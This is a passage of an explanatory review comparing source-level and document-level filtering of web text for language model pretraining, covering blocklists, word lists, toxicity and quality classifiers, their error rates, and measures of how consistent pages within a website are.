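# Filtering Language Model Training Data by Source or by Document, and the Effects on Model Behavior

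## What does it mean to filter training text by source or by document?

Filtering training data means choosing which text a language model will not learn from. In pretraining, a large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text that now runs to trillions of tokens. Most of this text comes from the web, and developers discard most of the web text they collect before training starts. They can filter by source, judging the website a page comes from, or by document, judging the words on the page.

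The text to be filtered usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A foundation of the same name builds it with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Each page is a document, and a host is a website as identified by its address, such as en.wikipedia.org. In *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) count 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in a single two-week crawl, or about 53 documents per host.

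No crawler can fetch the whole web, so Common Crawl has to choose what to fetch. It does this mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a host is to all the others in the network of links (Ostendorff, 2026, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*). The archive has therefore already been partly filtered by source before any developer uses it.

Most of the text the crawler collects is gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates rather than natural language, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the widely used C4 corpus. Developers therefore filter mainly to get a better model. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), who built a corpus of five trillion tokens from Common Crawl, note in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* that training on unfiltered web text produces poor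 models. In practice, a poor model is one that scores low on benchmarks, the standard tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge.

Developers also want to keep abuse out of the model's own writing. This matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their makers can't put a moderation tool between the model and the user, as a company can when it serves a model through its own website. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Toxicity of the Commons* that safety for open-weight models has to begin with the training data. Dangerous knowledge is a separate worry, because a page of bomb-making instructions that developers want to keep out of training may be polite and well written.

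Other motives are legal. Arnett and colleagues mention a suit against OpenAI over copyrighted newspaper text, and Common Crawl publishes every legal opt-out request it has received from publishers. Privacy is another motive. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers choose training text, includes a classifier (a model that sorts or scores text) that flags sensitive personal information.

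### Address or text

A source-level filter keeps or drops a page based on where it comes from. It may use the page's address, the links that point to it, or someone's opinion of the site, but it never uses the page's text. A document-level filter keeps or drops each page based on the text itself.

| Filter | Information it uses | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist: drops every page on the listed websites | Address | Source-level |
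| Allowlist: admits the listed websites and no others | Address, and the judgement of whoever chose the sites | Source-level |
| Link seeding: admits pages that people have linked to and approved of, for instance on a forum | Links and votes | Source-level |
| URL word score: drops pages with suspicious words in the address | Words of the address | In between |
| Word list: drops any page that contains a listed term | Text | Document-level |
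| Toxicity classifier: scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive, obscene or threatening | Text | Document-level |
| Quality classifier: scores how closely a page resembles text chosen as good | Text | Document-level |

The word list is a document-level filter, because a program has to search the text of the page to apply it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a study of C4, calls it a "blocklist", which causes some confusion because the term usually means a list of websites elsewhere.

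Scoring the words in a page's web address is a borderline case between filtering by source and filtering by document. The program never opens the page, and Xu and colleagues classify address rules as metadata. But an address often includes the page's title, which is part of the author's own text, and two pages on the same host can get different results.

If *x* is a page, a filter that uses a list of hosts has the form keep(*x*) = g(host(*x*)), so it keeps or drops all the pages on a host together. A toxicity classifier keeps *x* when s(text(*x*)) < τ, where s is the score and τ is the threshold at which the developer starts dropping pages. For a quality classifier the inequality is reversed, because low scores mark the bad pages. Xu and colleagues prove a related limit on sampling. If all the pages of a site must share one weight, no choice of weights can single out one page from a site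 that has several. A page-by-page rule has no such limit. In principle it could reproduce any blocklist by dropping all the pages of the listed sites, but a classifier that receives only text can't reliably tell which pages those are.

Most filters that developers run today work by document, using only the text. Ostendorff finds only two exceptions in production pipelines: blocking listed domains and seeding corpora from links on social media.

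### Quality and toxicity

Filters also differ in purpose, whether they work by source or by document. A quality filter is meant to keep text that will make the model better at its tasks, and a toxicity filter to remove text that readers would find abusive, obscene or threatening.

"Quality" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. Ostendorff uses it for a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be in pretraining, and adds that this is only a proxy for benchmark scores. Xu and colleagues define it relative to a single training run, where an example is high quality if using some of the training budget on it improves the target from the model's current state. Under either definition, a racist essay in fluent academic prose could count as high quality, and an inoffensive page of shop menus could count as low quality.

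These filters also remove very different amounts of text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven document-level filters over samples of Common Crawl and measured how much of the text mentioning named people each one removed. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 11 to 17%, depending on the group the people belonged to, and one modelled on pages linked from Reddit removed 33 to 45%. So when a developer reports that "filtering" changed a model, it matters a good deal which kind of filter was used.

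Source-level lists can also serve more than one purpose. RefinedWeb, the corpus that Penedo and colleagues built, excludes pornographic and gambling sites, but also Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub. The team left out the last three, which it did not consider harmful, partly so that others could combine RefinedWeb with hand-chosen corpora without duplicating text.

### One page, several filters

Any filter can make two kinds of mistake. It can drop a page the developer would have wanted (a false positive) or keep a page the developer wanted removed (a false negative).

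Dodge and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives in C4's word-list filter. They grouped 100,000 of the pages it had removed into 50 clusters, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% of pages may have been hateful, and C4's makers wanted to remove hateful text as well, so 69% is not the false-positive rate. The filter also misses hateful text and sexual innuendo that contain none of the listed words.

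Filtering by source would keep or remove a nurse's post about contraception for teenagers along with everything else on its blogging platform, including recipes, football gossip and some pornography. RefinedWeb's blocklist of about 4.6 million sites comes from Université Toulouse Capitole in France, which first compiled it to block websites on university networks. The university's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017) keep sex education apart from pornography, in a separate list of 20 websites that "can be misdetected as porn". This helps specialist sites but not the nurse's post, which is on a general platform.

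Penedo and colleagues found fewer than 100 domains, including blogging platforms, that did not belong on the blocklist, but these were so prolific that they accounted for a significant part of everything the list removed. The original list would have removed the nurse's post and the recipes. The corrected list leaves them in, but it also leaves in the pornography on the same platform, unless each blog has its own host name and the list includes the offending one. An allowlist would probably exclude the whole platform, since people who compile allowlists tend to pick sites that they know and trust throughout.

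The URL word score is less strict. RefinedWeb's rules treat "sex" as a soft word and drop an address only when it contains at least two soft words. An address ending in "sex-education" passes, but one ending in "sex-and-webcam-safety" would fail because "webcam" is also a soft word.

C4's word list also contains "sex", and one match anywhere in a document's text is enough to exclude it, so the filter removes the post. It also removes the pornography on the same platform, which the corrected blocklist could not do.

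A classifier's decision depends on the document's wording and the threshold. A toxicity classifier would probably give a calm medical post a low score, though classifiers can also react to single words. Arnett and colleagues found that one trained on web text was oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army" when they tried it on old books and newspapers. A quality classifier might accept the post if it reads like a textbook and reject it if it is chatty. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed one such classifier's decision for about 7% of them.

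### What the model does afterwards

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example instructions, people's preferences between answers, or other kinds of reward. One part of post-training, called alignment training, teaches the model to refuse requests for things like a threatening letter. Filtering applies only to pretraining, and post-training may hide or undo its effects on the finished assistant.

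Researchers who want to know what a filter has done to a model can measure three behaviors.

- Toxic generation is the model's tendency to write toxic text itself. The common test gives the model the opening of a sentence and scores the continuation with a toxicity classifier, sometimes the same classifier that did the filtering.
- Toxicity identification is the model's ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, with human labels as the standard.
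- Refusal is how often, and in which cases, the model declines a request. Errors run both ways here too. An assistant may comply when it should not, or it may over-refuse, turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Declining to explain contraception to the nurse's readers would be an example.

Filtering may affect the three differently. A model trained on text without slurs is unlikely to write them, but it may also fail to recognise them, which content moderation requires. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic documents made models worse at classifying toxicity.

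### A short history

At first, developers did little filtering because they chose the text by hand. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and Stranisci and Hardmeier note that its developers ran no quality checks on either.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose training text for its 2019 model, GPT-2. OpenAI collected the pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least 3 karma, the site's measure of upvotes. The paper treats karma as a rough sign that other users found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*). This counts as source-level selection, even though it picks single pages rather than whole hosts, because it relied on the votes of users, some of whom had presumably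 read the page, and not on a program that analyzed the page's text.

C4, also from 2019, went back to using Common Crawl and filtering by text. It started with one month of the crawl, and its filters kept only lines that ended in punctuation and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences or any term from a public list of "bad" words. According to Dodge and colleagues, the list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

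In 2020, OpenAI used a quality classifier to filter crawled web pages for GPT-3. It took Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text, and dropped crawled pages that were too unlike them. Together with the removal of duplicates, this cut the text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The method filters by document, but the examples of good text came from chosen sources, so Reddit users' votes indirectly affected which pages were kept, even among pages never linked on Reddit.

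In 2023 RefinedWeb returned to filtering by web address, but only for adult content and sites such as scams and file hosts. Penedo and colleagues gave two reasons for not filtering this material by its text: classifiers tend to remove too much writing from minorities, and word lists remove medical and legal pages. They still used document-level rules to remove spam and repetition. Their adult filter also depended partly on page text, because they chose its suspicious words partly by looking at pages flagged by ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier.

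Some later corpora are filtered by source and others by document. Arnett and colleagues report that FineWeb and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 rely on blocklists of web addresses, while the developers of Dolma, another open corpus, used classifiers for hateful and sexual text. It is harder to find out what the large companies do. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers describe no filtering of harmful text. Most of the public evidence on either kind of filter therefore comes from open corpora and from models that researchers trained to study filtering.

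## How is each kind of filter built, and what does it take out?

Source-level filters usually run first because they take little computation. A program can look up a page's address in a list before extracting any text, and each page it drops leaves one fewer for the slower filters that follow. The public lists consist almost entirely of pornographic sites and match a small share of the crawl. Document-level filters remove far more text, mostly because it is spam, repetitive or unlike what the developer wants, and only occasionally because it is harmful.

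### Blocking websites

Penedo and colleagues used ten of a blocklist's categories to filter RefinedWeb. The adult category has 4,516,478 entries, about 99% of the total. Phishing and malware sites make up most of the rest, with 42,445, while the category for hate and racism has 390. The blocklist is therefore mainly a pornography filter and is unlikely to keep much racism out of the training data.

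The team tested the list on 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%, with between 1 and 79,000 matches per site. The team then inspected by hand every site with more than 4,000 matches, found the blogging platforms described above and some pop culture news sites, and removed them from the list. This check would have missed a wrongly listed site with 3,000 matches. One such error would have little effect, but a list of 4.6 million entries could contain many.

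The URL word score is there to catch adult sites that the list misses. It uses three sets of words:

- Strict words, such as the names of well-known porn sites, count anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word or broken up by dots and hyphens. Some sites break up words in this way to get past filters.
- Hard words, such as "porn" and "xxx", count only as whole words.
- Soft words, such as "escort", follow the two-word rule from the sex education example above.

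The filter drops a page that contains even one strict or hard match. The strict list omits ambiguous strings such as "ass", which is also part of "massachusetts".

Penedo and colleagues call their approach "neutral filtering" and used classifiers only to identify the language of a page. Their worries about minority writing and medical pages came from studies of document-level filters. Those studies give good reason to distrust classifiers and word lists, but they don't show whether a blocklist is any more neutral.

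*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer pipeline that starts with the same blocklist and a similar three-level word score. It reports what each stage removed from 10,000 files of a 2025 crawl. The percentages for the URL stages don't match the reported input size, so the table below adds a recalculated column.

| Stage | Pages removed | Tokens removed | Share as reported | Share of the stated 424.9 billion tokens |
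|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 12,057 | 16.8 million | 0.26% | 0.004% |
| Strict words | 343 | 0.5 million | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Hard words | 2,545 | 3.7 million | 0.06% | 0.0009% |
| Soft words | 396 | 0.6 million | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The shares reported for the URL stages imply an input of about 6.4 billion tokens, about 66 times smaller than the stated input. The percentages from language identification onwards fit the stated input. The most likely explanation is that the URL rows come from a smaller sample. Their reported share of 0.26% is much closer to RefinedWeb's 0.73% than the 0.004% obtained by dividing by the stated input. The token counts in the full table also fall about 9 billion short of adding up, and scaling the URL rows up to the stated input would close roughly two thirds of that gap. Either way, the URL stages removed very few tokens, while language identification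 alone removed 81%.

FLUX also uses more of the blocklist than RefinedWeb does, removing sites in any category. Taken literally, this rule would remove the Toulouse list's 20 sex education sites too.

WanJuan-CC, an English web corpus from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has the longest blocklist of these corpora, with 13 million sites. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) combined it with a list of 36,289 words and two BERT classifiers, one for toxicity and one for pornography, which they trained further on labelled examples. Together, the four filters removed 14.3% of the pages that reached them, about twenty times RefinedWeb's 0.73%. The paper doesn't report how much each filter removed, so we can't tell from this whether a longer blocklist removes more. The pages had also been through a much harsher deduplication step, which discarded 90% of them.

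The pornography classifier is a document-level filter built with source-level information. Jin and colleagues took 100,000 pages from sites on a public list of porn domains and an equal number of other pages. They used a labelling service to correct mistakes, kept 60,000 pages, and trained the classifier on their text. The classifier can flag a pornographic page on an unlisted site. It may also reproduce some of the list's errors, though the extra labelling should have caught many of them.

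### Admitting only chosen websites

An allowlist needs people who know which sites are good. Part of the web text in ROOTS, the multilingual corpus behind the 2022 open model BLOOM, came from sites on an allowlist. Contributors chose the web addresses to admit, and the team took pages at those addresses from Common Crawl instead of crawling the sites itself, a method it called pseudo-crawling.

Penedo and colleagues mention this method as a response to the finding that heavy filtering affects minorities most. They did not use it because they wanted three to six trillion tokens for RefinedWeb, and hand curation is slow and yields little text per source.

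ROOTS used document filters as well as its source allowlist. Its makers dropped documents with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam, according to Arnett and colleagues, and used a small language model trained on Wikipedia to score how predictable each document was. Any effect of ROOTS on a model therefore reflects both kinds of filter.

### Word lists

C4's filter drops a page that contains even one word from its list, while the ROOTS filter uses the proportion of listed words. The difference matters most for long documents. Suppose one word in 10,000 of ordinary, harmless prose is on the list, and these words are scattered at random. A page of *n* words then survives C4's rule with probability (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which is 95% for a 500-word blog post and 37% for a 10,000-word court judgment. The proportion of listed words is the same in both, so a rule based on proportions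 would treat them alike.

Neither rule accounts for what a word means on a given page. Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, all referring to female dogs or other animals. Jin and colleagues tried to limit the removal of harmless text by leaving off their list any words that would delete too much, and relied on the classifiers to catch what the shorter list missed. C4's list also removes text in some dialects more than others, which a later section covers.

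Gowtham and colleagues dropped C4's word list. They compared four versions of their pipeline by training a small model (530 million parameters) on the output of each and averaging its scores on nine benchmarks.

| Version | Tokens left after removing duplicates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| URL filters and language identification only | 42.4 billion | 41.8 |
| Plus document rules, including C4's word list | 23.4 billion | 44.2 |
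| Plus line cleaning and an extra quality rule | 21.0 billion | 44.7 |
| Word list removed, more line cleaning | 27.2 billion | 45.5 |

The paper attributes much of the last step to removing the word list. That may be right, but the team added six new line-cleaning rules at the same time and ran each version only once. Someone would have to test the two changes separately to know.

The FLUX paper says its new line-level rules handle the same "noise classes" as the word list they replace. The rules remove things like cookie banners, navigation menus, dates and leftover code, but none is designed to catch obscene or abusive words. Without the word list, only FLUX's URL stages target adult or abusive material, and the nine benchmarks would not show whether dropping the list made the model more toxic.

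### How quality classifiers learn what is good

Most quality classifiers learn from two piles of text, one that the developer considers good and one of ordinary web pages. The usual tool is fastText, a fast and simple text classifier. It has a vector (a list of numbers) for every word and, in most of these filters, for every pair of neighbouring words. To score a page it averages the vectors into one, *v̄*, and computes

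s(*x*) = σ(*w* · *v̄*(*x*) + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are weights learned from the two piles and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Apart from neighbouring pairs, the order of the words plays no part. A page that argues for a claim and one that quotes the claim to refute it can get nearly the same score.

The choice of texts for each pile therefore matters most. For RedPajama, a 2023 open corpus, the good pile was Wikipedia and the other was a random sample of Common Crawl. For DCLM, a widely used 2024 corpus and benchmark for comparing data filters, the good pile came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. As a result, DCLM's classifier favours pages that read like answers to questions, whereas a classifier trained on Wikipedia favours pages that read like an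 encyclopedia.

FLUX uses DCLM's classifier alongside a second one built to favour pages that resemble benchmark questions. For the second, Gowtham and colleagues measured how similar about a million web pages were to the training questions of nine benchmarks. They drew 100,000 good examples from the most similar tenth and 100,000 ordinary ones from the rest. A page gets into the corpus if either classifier scores it highly enough:

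s_DCLM(*x*) ≥ 0.025 or s_benchmark(*x*) ≥ 0.76.

Developers use these scores to rank pages, and pick whichever threshold leaves the amount of text they want or gives the best model. That is why the first threshold can be as low as 0.025, a score that the classifier gives to pages it rates as very unlikely to have come from the good pile. Here the two classifiers together kept 27% of the text. FLUX got 50 billion usable tokens from a single crawl this way, compared with 40 billion for DCLM.

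A model with 3 billion parameters trained on the resulting data averaged 51.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for one trained on DCLM's data. The same nine benchmarks supplied the questions for the second classifier. The team used the training questions and not the test questions, so this isn't cheating. But text chosen for its resemblance to the benchmarks can be expected to raise scores on them, so the result is weak evidence that the text is better for anything else.

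To build FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, its makers asked a large language model, Llama 3 70B, to rate pages for educational value instead of collecting a set of good examples. They then trained a classifier with about 110 million parameters to predict the ratings. This classifier takes word order and context into account, but it needs more compute than fastText. Gowtham and colleagues found that a classifier of this size took 21.5 hours to process 100 billion tokens, compared with half an hour for fastText. They also say this kind of filtering often keeps less than 10% of the text.

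FLUX is probably typical of open pipelines from 2025 and 2026 in applying a blocklist, then simple rules, then deduplication, then one or more fastText classifiers. It takes the idea of combining several classifiers from GneissWeb, another recent pipeline. The newest parts of these pipelines mostly concern quality. FLUX's source-level filtering is close to what RefinedWeb used in 2023.

### How much of the gain is just a change of subject

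A quality classifier could improve a model by selecting the better-written pages on every subject, or by shifting the corpus towards subjects that benchmarks test, such as science, and away from shopping and sport. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the improvement comes from this shift in subjects.

"Organize the Web" sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. It calls these categories "domains", though in most of the literature on filtering a domain is a website. All of its results about domains therefore concern a page's topic or format, not its source. The paper rejects grouping pages by website because there are too many sites. One sample of Common Crawl had 14.7 million sites with 1,000 pages or fewer.

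Researchers tested a quality filter by measuring how much of its output fell into each of 576 combinations of topic and format. They then built a second corpus with the same proportions but picked the pages within each combination at random. If a model trained on this corpus does as well as one trained on the filter's output, the filter's choice of pages within each combination adds nothing.

| Training text | Average score on nine benchmarks | Share of the filter's gain |
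|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | – |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 | 100% |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random pages | 53.8 | 84% |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1 | 100% |
| DCLM's mix, random pages | 52.8 | 35% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier improves benchmark scores mostly by changing the mix of topics and page types. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, changing the mix alone reproduces 73% of the gain. DCLM's classifier depends much more on picking particular pages. Both classifiers raise the share of politics, health, science and history, and of tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier changes the topics more, while DCLM's keeps more entertainment, games, comment sections and creative writing.

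FineWeb-Edu's filter lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, from 57.5 without any filter to 56.0. Pages on hobbies, fashion and the home help models do well on HellaSwag, but an educational filter tends to remove them. When Wettig and colleagues kept the classifier but set the mix themselves, the HellaSwag score rose to 62.5 and the average to 56.2, higher than with either method alone. All of these models had 1 billion parameters, and Wettig and colleagues warn that the best mix may be different for larger ones.

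If websites specialise by topic, these results suggest that a source-level filter could capture a good part of FineWeb-Edu's gain, and rather less of DCLM's, without analysing the text. Wettig and colleagues did not test this, and the mix they reproduced depends on format as well as topic.

### Toxicity classifiers

Several of the toxicity classifiers in these pipelines were trained on the same set of online comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied the comments for a public competition, with human labels for six kinds of abuse, including threats, insults and identity hate. For WanJuan-CC, Jin and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether a comment had any of the six labels, which they counted as toxic. Dolma's filters for hateful and sexual text are two fastText classifiers, also trained on Jigsaw's data.

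These filters are therefore trained on short comments but applied to whole web pages. Their training labels also reflect people's reactions to rude comments rather than a general idea of harm, so the filters may miss a polite page that recommends starvation diets.

Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, an online service that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related attributes. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 research papers by how they used the service. In 29 of them it filtered pretraining data, and in 61 it helped to evaluate language models, for instance by scoring their output. Perspective is still available in December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new users in February, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to filter a new corpus or rescore an old model's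 output.

Jin and colleagues used Perspective, Jigsaw's scoring service, to compare WanJuan-CC with other corpora. They scored 100,000 documents from each, plotted the percentage of documents above every possible threshold, and measured the area under the curve. If the thresholds run from 0 to 1, this area is 100 times the average score. For toxicity, the area was 3.45 for WanJuan-CC and 4.48 for RefinedWeb, so the average document scored about 0.03 in WanJuan-CC and 0.04 in RefinedWeb. The difference was larger for sexually explicit text, at 1.28 against 2.42. WanJuan-CC does look cleaner, but its filter was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so the comparison provides little evidence about harms that neither the filter nor Perspective can detect.

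A toxicity classifier also removes good text. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) labelled the pages of more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots for toxicity, quality and subject. Pages on sensitive subjects such as war and protests had the third-highest share of high-quality text of any subject, but also high toxicity scores. Most of these pages were news articles. The researchers suggest that losing such text is why earlier toxicity filters made models worse at other tasks.

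Another experiment used the labels to decide how often a model sees each group of pages in training. Grouping pages by quality raised the average benchmark score from 56.8 to as much as 57.9, whereas grouping them by toxicity lowered it to 55.0 or less. The experiment didn't delete any pages, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Scanned books have no useful address

All the source-level filters described so far depend on text coming from a website whose address indicates what it contains. This is a problem for Common Corpus, the collection that Arnett and colleagues set out to clean, because it consists largely of books and newspapers old enough to be out of copyright. Much of it comes from scans that software converted into text. If such a book is on the web at all, it is probably on the site of a library or archive, together with thousands of others. A blocklist would have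 to drop the whole library or keep all of it, and lists made for blocking pornography don't include libraries. Catalogue information such as author, publisher or date might replace the address, but it would need new lists.

The remaining option is document-level filtering, which also has trouble with old text. The web-trained classifier that overrated the toxicity of "fear" and "army" also gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, which are common in old newspapers. Scanning errors add to the problem. Deleting everything suspicious would also do more harm here than on the web, because there is much less old text available.

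Arnett and colleagues built their own classifier, Celadon, which scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of five scales: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Llama 3.1 scored two million passages, and Celadon was trained on about 640,000 of them. Celadon can process 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama takes 205 minutes.

On the disability scale, Celadon agreed with Llama's label 98.5% of the time, but about 98% of the training passages score 0 on that scale, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well. The team therefore also reports a weighted accuracy that corrects for this, which is between 70% and 75% on all five scales. Both figures measure only agreement with Llama. People checked Llama's own labels on about 15 passages, far too few to estimate how often Llama was right.

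The thresholds are lenient, and the filter removes very little text. Celadon's five scores add up to at most 15. Most passages that total 3 or less go into the corpus unchanged, a language model rewrites those that total 7 or more, and those in between get a content warning.

### Text about a harm and harmful text

Many of the false positives above occur because news reports of hate crimes and advice pages about suicide share vocabulary with the material that developers want to remove. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides text into three classes, where most filters have two. "Toxic" text, such as a page that encourages anorexia, promotes a harm or helps someone commit it. "Topical" text, such as a page about recovering from an eating disorder, discusses the harm neutrally or tries to prevent it. Everything else is "safe".

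They first wrote a long prompt that has GPT-4o sort pages into these classes for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm. They then used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a model small enough to run on a large corpus. HarmFormer takes in up to 1,024 tokens at once, twice as many as the BERT-style models they compared it with.

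HarmFormer has an overall F1 score of 0.85. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model both finds most of the toxic pages and raises few false alarms. HarmFormer does well on sexual content (0.91) and self-harm (0.88) but badly on hate and violence (0.51), where it finds only 44% of the toxic pages. Many of its false alarms are pages that report a hateful incident without endorsing it, a distinction the three classes were meant to capture.

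The labels in this test came from the GPT-4o prompt, so the 0.85 measures how well HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels, which are sometimes wrong. Against 491 pages labelled by two human experts, the prompt scored 0.83 overall and 0.67 on hate and violence. Perspective scored 0.63 on the same pages and missed about half of the toxic ones. On a separate set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI with human labels, HarmFormer scored 0.73 and Perspective scored 0.66. HarmFormer therefore seems to improve on Perspective, but by less than the 0.85 suggests.

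Mendu and colleagues also ran the prompt on a million pages from each of raw Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table gives the percentage of pages labelled toxic for each harm, and the percentage labelled topical.

| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Illegal activity | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
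| Self-harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| All toxic pages | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| All topical pages | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

Only sexual content falls sharply in both filtered corpora. Hate and misinformation make up a larger share of C4 and FineWeb than of the raw crawl. Quality rules remove many shopping pages and other junk, so whatever they leave becomes a larger share of the total. This probably explains most of the rise in topical pages. Training on FineWeb exposes a model to hateful pages about as often as training on the raw crawl does, and to pages that encourage self-harm more often.

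The prompt's errors make the small differences in the table unreliable, especially for hate, where the shares are tiny and the prompt performs worst, but the drop in sexual content is large enough to trust.

Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity of both C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters. C4 does use a keyword filter, but Arnett and colleagues describe FineWeb's filter as a blocklist of web addresses. Comparing the two corpora is therefore a rough way to compare a document-level filter with a source-level one. The figure for sexual content is 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb. The corpora also differ in their quality rules and in the crawls they draw on, so the difference may not come from these filters at all. A fair comparison would apply each filter to the same pages.

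## How well does a website predict what is on its pages?

A source-level filter works better the more similar the pages on each host are. Most hosts fall somewhere between a site that publishes only pornography and a blogging platform with posts on many subjects. Statisticians have a standard way to measure how similar the members of a group are.

### The intraclass correlation

Suppose a classifier has scored many pages from many hosts. The score of page *i* on host *j* is

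Y_ij = μ + u_j + r_ij,

where μ is the overall average, u_j is the amount by which host *j*'s own average differs from it, and r_ij is the amount by which the page differs from its host's average. If u has variance τ² across hosts and r has variance σ² within them, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-host variance in page scores divided by the total variance. *Do I Even Need a Multilevel Model?* (2026), a statistics paper, explains that a value of 0 means the groups make no difference, and a value near 1 means most of the variance comes from differences between groups. Here the groups are hosts, so if the ICC were 0, knowing a page's host would not help predict its score. If it were 1, every page on a host would have the same score, and a list of hosts could select the same pages as the classifier.

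In October 2026, Ostendorff reported how much page scores vary between hosts, using 3.01 million pages on 532,628 hosts in a Common Crawl snapshot from early 2024. Ten fastText classifiers scored the pages, six for quality and four for topic. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, so differences between hosts account for roughly half of the variation in scores.

An ICC of 0.5 is less helpful to a source-level filter than it may sound, because the standard deviation of scores within a host is still about 71% of the standard deviation over all pages (√(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.71). In a smaller sample, for which Ostendorff gives each classifier's result, sites are about as consistent in quality as in topic. The four topic classifiers have ICCs of 0.47 to 0.58, and the quality classifiers range from 0.46 to 0.65.

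Some of the variation between hosts is due to language. DCLM's quality classifier gives English hosts an average score of 0.04 and other hosts 0.37. The smaller sample has about equal numbers of English and other hosts, so language alone would produce a variance of roughly 0.027, over 40% of the classifier's between-host variance of 0.060. DCLM's ICC might be quite different in an English-only corpus. But the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives both groups an average of 0.22 and still has an ICC of 0.55, so language can't be the general explanation for differences between hosts.

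An ICC near one half also means that a few pages are enough to get a rough idea of a host. Ostendorff compared the share of high-quality pages in a small sample from each host with the share among the host's remaining pages. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.53 for a three-page sample and 0.57 for five pages, and it levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. Averaging helps because the quirks of single pages partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *m* pages as

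*m* · ICC / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ICC),

which for an ICC of 0.5 is 0.5 with one page, 0.75 with three and 0.83 with five. So it is fairly easy to learn what a host is like on average, but any single page on it may still be very different.

Sampling could replace the opinions and old lists behind most source-level filters. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that scores three pages from every host, then fetches the remaining pages from the hosts whose samples score best. Per page fetched, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as a crawler that visits every host to the same depth, though the advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew. This method is a hybrid of source and document filtering, since it reads three pages and judges the host's other pages by their address. It may work less well on other data, because Common Crawl had already chosen which pages to fetch and the analysis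 left out hosts with very few pages.

### Toxicity seems to cluster less

All ten classifiers measure quality or topic. A developer who wants to remove abuse needs the ICC for toxicity across websites, but no one seems to have published it. The closest evidence comes from social media and news.

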